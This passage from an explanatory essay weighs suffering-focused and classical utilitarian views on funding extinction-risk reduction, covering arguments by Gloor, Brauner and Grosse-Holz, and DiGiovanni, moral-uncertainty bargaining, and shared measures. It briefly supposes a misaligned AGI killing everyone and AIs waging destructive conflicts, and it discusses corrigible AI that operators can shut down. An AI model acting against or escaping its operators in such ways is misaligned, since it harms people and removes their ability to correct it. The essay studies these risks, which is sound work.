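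Gloor thinks the same reasoning gives downside-focused people little reason to prevent extinction. If humans die out, they will never settle space and cause suffering there. They also won't relieve suffering on other planets, but the universe looks empty, so there may be none to relieve. Most catastrophes would only delay settlement. Gloor estimates a chance of at least 80% that civilization would eventually recover from a nuclear war or a pandemic and settle space. The survivors might have worse values or get into more dangerous arms races, which is a reason to prevent such catastrophes. He tentatively concludes that this reason doesn't fully make up for the added risk from settlement.

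Like other suffering-focused authors, he opposes any attempt to make extinction more likely. He even considers preventing extinction part of a fair compromise with people who want humanity to survive.

AI is an exception because a misaligned AGI that killed everyone could settle space itself, so preventing that kind of extinction changes who settles space rather than whether it is settled. Gloor expects an aligned AGI to avoid much of the suffering that an indifferent one would cause in its workers and simulations, but he worries about attempts at alignment that narrowly fail. He concludes that alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused people if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them. He rates AI policy even more highly, especially efforts to prevent arms races.

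The donor therefore needs to know which extinction risk her money would reduce. By Gloor's reasoning, funding careful alignment research could be among the best donations a downside-focused person can make, while funding nuclear war shelters could be slightly harmful.

### Whether the worst outcomes are neglected

David Althaus and Gloor argued in 2016 that people who care about the long-term future neglect s-risks. They compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, each of which stands for a possible future. Some tickets bring utopia and others bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Someone who cares mainly about suffering should try to remove the worst tickets from the lottery rather than buy more tickets.

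Althaus and Gloor gave several reasons why people might overlook the bad tickets. Thinking about vast suffering is unpleasant, and people tend to believe what they hope is true. Preventing extinction also appeals to people's wish to save themselves and their families, while s-risks mostly threaten strange minds in the distant future. Some prominent effective altruists had told the two that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering, but Althaus and Gloor thought nobody had the evidence to be that confident.

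They also pointed out that people underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. If an s-risk could come about in 20 independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 18%. But this argument depends on the estimate for each scenario. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the total is only about one in 50,000.

In 2016, the Center on Long-Term Risk was the only organization that focused mainly on s-risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering now works on them too. In its guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk still describes s-risks as very neglected, although it thinks the worst ones are much less likely than extinction. It also notes that people with other motives may already be doing some of the most useful work. For example, many people try to reduce political polarization because they want better government, and less polarization might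 also reduce s-risks.

Neglect can change even a classical utilitarian's choice of project. With the table's figures, she prefers the extinction project by 9 to 2.9. But if so few people had funded worst-case work that money for it went a little more than three times as far as in the table, she would prefer the worst-case project.

### The case for preventing extinction

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that most people who judge actions by their effects on welfare should want to prevent extinction. They assume that nearly all future beings will live in futures where humans or their successors settle space, so they first ask whether settling space would be good.

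Projecting the present into space gives no clear answer, because whether total welfare is positive depends on how animals are weighted. In one model of the welfare of humans, farmed animals and wild animals, the total was positive if each animal counted in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if each counted in proportion to the square root of that number. The square root gives small animals far more weight relative to humans. An insect with 100,000 neurons counts for about 1/850,000 of a human by the first method and 1/920 by the second.

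They therefore turn to what future agents will want, which might be what we would want after careful reflection, the exact opposite, or something we don't care about. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the exact opposite is very unlikely because there are so many other things to want. So they expect agents who deliberately create happy or miserable minds to spend much more on happy ones. Most of the danger comes from side effects, such as digital workers who suffer because nobody cares about them. They conclude that space settlement is bad in expectation only if one gives suffering a relatively large extra weight.

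Brauner and Grosse-Holz, like Gloor, give little weight to the common argument that humanity should survive so that our wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. Descendants wise enough to refrain from settling space would probably have settled it humanely. The worst futures are run by indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't refrain. In a model where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option to refrain added only 0.07.

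The universe might not stay empty without us. Other intelligent animals might evolve on Earth, or extraterrestrials might settle the region we would have settled. We would probably like their values less than those of our own descendants, so even someone who expects human settlement to be bad might prefer it to settlement by these others. The universe might also already contain suffering that only a surviving humanity could relieve.

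Finally, efforts to prevent extinction can also prevent smaller catastrophes. Pandemics and nuclear wars are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and such a catastrophe could worsen the survivors' values and make them less cooperative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing these smaller catastrophes does about half as much long-term good as preventing extinction. Many of these efforts also promote peace and coordination between countries.

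They conclude that preventing extinction is extremely valuable on many views. They think targeted work on extinction risks other than AI probably looks "somewhat unexciting or neutral" on the most skeptical combination of views they can construct. Gloor reaches a similar conclusion for downside-focused people. The larger disagreement is about how many people should hold such views and how confident anyone can be about the facts.

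### The facts in dispute

Part of Anthony DiGiovanni's 2021 critique of their argument is about values. He argues that classical utilitarianism implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which a world full of tortured people can be better than a paradise if it also contains enough lives barely worth living. For example, a million people at +100 have a total of 10^8, while a billion at −100 and a trillion at +1 have a total of 9 × 10^11. DiGiovanni thinks this is at least as hard to accept as anything suffering-focused views imply. He points out that weak negative utilitarians face the same problem, although it takes more of the barely good lives. With k = 15, ten trillion would be enough.

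The rest of the critique concerns facts, starting with what our descendants will do with their power. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect them to reflect on their values and improve them. DiGiovanni replies that a civilization that spreads will probably be one that values spreading life, and that more life brings more suffering even if everyone has good intentions. He supposes there is a one-in-a-million chance that humans will spread wildlife to a million planets like Earth, or simulate that much wildlife. The expected result is one extra Earth's worth of wild animals, which would cancel the benefit of ending all wild animal suffering on Earth, even if humans were otherwise certain to end it. The probability is made up, but the example shows that a tiny risk can outweigh a large benefit when the possible scale is so large.

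He also argues that bad things are easier to create than good ones. Many people think a good world needs freedom, knowledge and relationships as well as pleasure, while intense pain is terrible by itself. If so, a civilization that takes little care will create much more bad than good. This gives people who value many things a good reason not to be optimistic. The argument has less force for classical utilitarians who value only happiness, because they have no obvious reason to think pleasure is more complicated than pain.

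The dispute over extraterrestrials comes down to two numbers. Let p be the chance that someone else settles our region if humans die out, and let x be how many times worse their settlement would be than ours. If human settlement is bad, survival is still the lesser evil when:

px > 1

If p is 20%, the others would have to be more than five times as bad as we would be. DiGiovanni thinks we have no good evidence that they would be that bad. They would also arrive millions or billions of years later and reach fewer galaxies, which lowers x.

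When considering the opportunity to relieve suffering elsewhere, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on goals we would endorse as on goals opposed to ours. DiGiovanni considers 10 to 1 the highest defensible ratio. If that ratio is used and the rest of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate is unchanged, human survival increases expected suffering. Because there is little evidence for either ratio and the conclusion reverses between them, the argument gives a suffering-focused donor very little reason to fund either side.

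DiGiovanni agrees that catastrophes short of extinction could be terrible for the long-term future, and he finds some work on preventing them promising. But he doubts that donors who want to prevent such catastrophes should fund projects chosen to prevent extinction. He also stresses that an action can have positive expected value without being the best use of money.

Some people have a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on any of these facts. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would mean about 7.6 billion premature deaths, based on the population when the paper was published. Someone who is neutral about creating happy people can still care a great deal about those deaths.

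People can also agree on the values and probabilities and still disagree about how to handle risk. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that people who judge actions by their consequences should give extra weight to the worse possible outcomes. Suppose a surviving humanity has a 60% chance of a future worth +100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100. The expected value is +20, so survival beats extinction at 0. Under one cautious rule, the value of survival is instead the worst value, −100, plus the possible gain of 200 multiplied by the square of its probability, or −100 + 200 × 0.36 = −28. Extinction then ranks higher, even though happiness and suffering count equally. Someone can accept this ranking and still deny that anyone may act on it, as with R. N. Smart's ruler.

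### Acting without knowing which theory is true

A donor may find both classical and negative utilitarianism plausible. She could act on the theory she thinks most likely, but then a 51% credence in classical utilitarianism would have the same effect as certainty. She could instead multiply each theory's score for an action by her credence in that theory and add the results. This takes every theory into account, but an extreme theory can dominate.

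Suppose she has 99% credence in classical utilitarianism and 1% in the lexical view. The lexical view doesn't give scores, but we can approximate it with a weak view that multiplies suffering by an enormous number M. The combined score is:

0.99(H − S) + 0.01(H − MS) = H − (0.99 + 0.01M)S

If a project adds a million units of happiness and one of suffering, its classical score is 999,999. With M at a billion, its combined score is about −9 million, so the donor must reject the project because of a theory she considers 99% likely to be false. A large enough M would let the lexical view outweigh any given amount of happiness.

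This result depends on a choice that neither theory settles. The formula assumes that a unit of happiness matters equally on both theories, but she could instead assume that a unit of suffering does. The lexical view's score then becomes H/M − S, which ranks outcomes exactly as H − MS does. But the project's combined score is now about +990,000, so she should fund it. Her overall weight on suffering falls from about 10 million to about 1.01.

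Gloor objects to following whichever theory seems to have more at stake, because he thinks this predictably favors upside-focused views. DiGiovanni answers that suffering-focused views can have equally large stakes, since the suffering they count also grows with the population. Both points support looking for a method that doesn't favor a theory just because its numbers are bigger.

One such method is a moral parliament. The donor imagines an assembly where each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and lets them negotiate and vote. The lexical view would have one delegate in a hundred. That delegate couldn't veto the project, but could vote for something others cared about in return for money to prevent the worst outcomes. If a bare majority decides everything, a theory with 51 delegates never has to compromise. Choosing by lottery, with each option's chance equal to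 its share of the votes, would give the minority some leverage.

Bargaining theory makes the idea of compromise more precise. Suppose the donor gives equal credence to the classical and absolute views, and imagines a representative of each who would control half of a budget of 100 if the two couldn't agree. The invented scores below are per unit of money.

| Use of the money | Classical | Absolute |
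|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction from causes other than AI | 10 | −2 |
| Preventing only the worst AI outcomes | 2 | 10 |
| AI safety work that does both | 8 | 7 |

If half the money goes to each view's preferred option, the classical total is 600 and the absolute total is 400. Putting all of it into the third option raises the totals to 800 and 700. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Here the gains over the even split are 200 and 300, and no other division of the money has a higher product.

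Nash's method gives the same answer if we multiply all of one theory's scores by a million, so a theory gets no extra influence from having higher stakes. But the answer depends on what happens without an agreement. If the classical view would control 70% of the budget by default, the best agreement would move 20 units of money from the third option to preventing extinction. The method also needs numerical scores, so we can include a lexical view only by approximating it.

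### Measures that both sides can support

The same reasoning applies to people who are certain of their values but have to share the world with others. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of one group that lobbies governments against space exploration while another lobbies for it. If their efforts cancel out, both have wasted money they could have spent on something they both want. Classical and negative utilitarians have many opportunities to fund shared goals because both consider astronomical suffering terrible, though they disagree about how much to give up for a small reduction in its probability.

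Gloor adds that it matters how people prevent suffering. If part of an otherwise happy future would be miserable, nearly everyone will support a solution that helps the miserable part, but few will support one that also prevents the happiness. This favors changing how AI develops over trying to keep the future small.

Designs that fail safely are an obvious candidate. A corrigible AI, for example, lets its operators correct it or shut it down. Gloor thinks this would give people more time to notice a flaw before it ruined the future. Like Yudkowsky, he would start with a limited system, such as one that helps to prevent arms races. The GPT-2 sign error is evidence that operators need a way to stop a faulty system, but it doesn't show that a much more capable AI would let them. Another objection is moral: malicious operators could use a corrigible AI too, so classical and negative utilitarians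 both have reason to want safeguards on who controls it.

Research on conflict between AI systems addresses a different danger. Two AIs might carry out threats or fight a war that leaves both worse off, even if neither values suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests several causes, including different but reasonable ideas of a fair agreement. One proposed remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a way of instructing the AIs that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been otherwise.

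For example, suppose two owners expect that a real war between their AIs would leave each side with 20 units. They instruct the AIs to replace any war with a harmless simulated one that leaves each side with 40, but to bargain exactly as if the war would be real. Without the second instruction, the AIs might fight more often because fighting would be less destructive. If both AIs follow the instructions, they reach the same agreements as before and lose less when they fail to agree.

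The evidence for this approach is mostly mathematical. It shows that such instructions can work between agents who follow them and can check that others do too, but not whether real AI systems will meet those conditions. This work still suits a shared budget because classical utilitarians also lose when war destroys resources, and the Center considers it more neglected than alignment.

Agreements between AI companies could help with both dangers. The Center argues that a race to build the first AGI discourages precautions against rare disasters, because they take time without making a product better on average. Companies could also strengthen their security and internal checks to keep malevolent people from taking control of a powerful system. These proposals rest on models of races and on what we know about dictators, not on trials of the measures. But people can support the proposals without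 settling how happiness compares with suffering.

Both sides also have reason to avoid irreversible choices. Once civilizations have settled distant stars, they may be too far apart to coordinate, so a moral mistake could become impossible to correct. Waiting gives people time to learn whether digital minds can suffer and what is owed to them. By Bostrom's figures, even a long delay loses very little value by classical utilitarian standards. A suffering-focused person gains more from waiting if people use the time to improve their values, and less if it mainly helps an indifferent civilization survive long enough to expand. The case for waiting is therefore stronger if people also work on AI conflict and the treatment of digital minds.

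Spreading suffering-focused values is harder to fit into a compromise. The Center warns that spreading them could provoke others to promote opposing values, and that people who adopt a crude version might take drastic actions whose consequences they poorly understand. It recommends arguments that open-minded people with other values would also welcome.

Some organizations have recently changed what they fund or study. The Center on Long-Term Risk, whose guide lists AI conflict as a focus area, now also works on model personas. EA Funds, which makes grants from donations, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and launching a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund will focus mainly on technical AI safety and governance, including governance after AGI, and will also consider work on making the future flourish. A suffering-focused donor would need to check which safety projects it supports, because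 if Gloor is right, alignment research that ignores the worst failures does little for her goals, even if it does much to prevent extinction.
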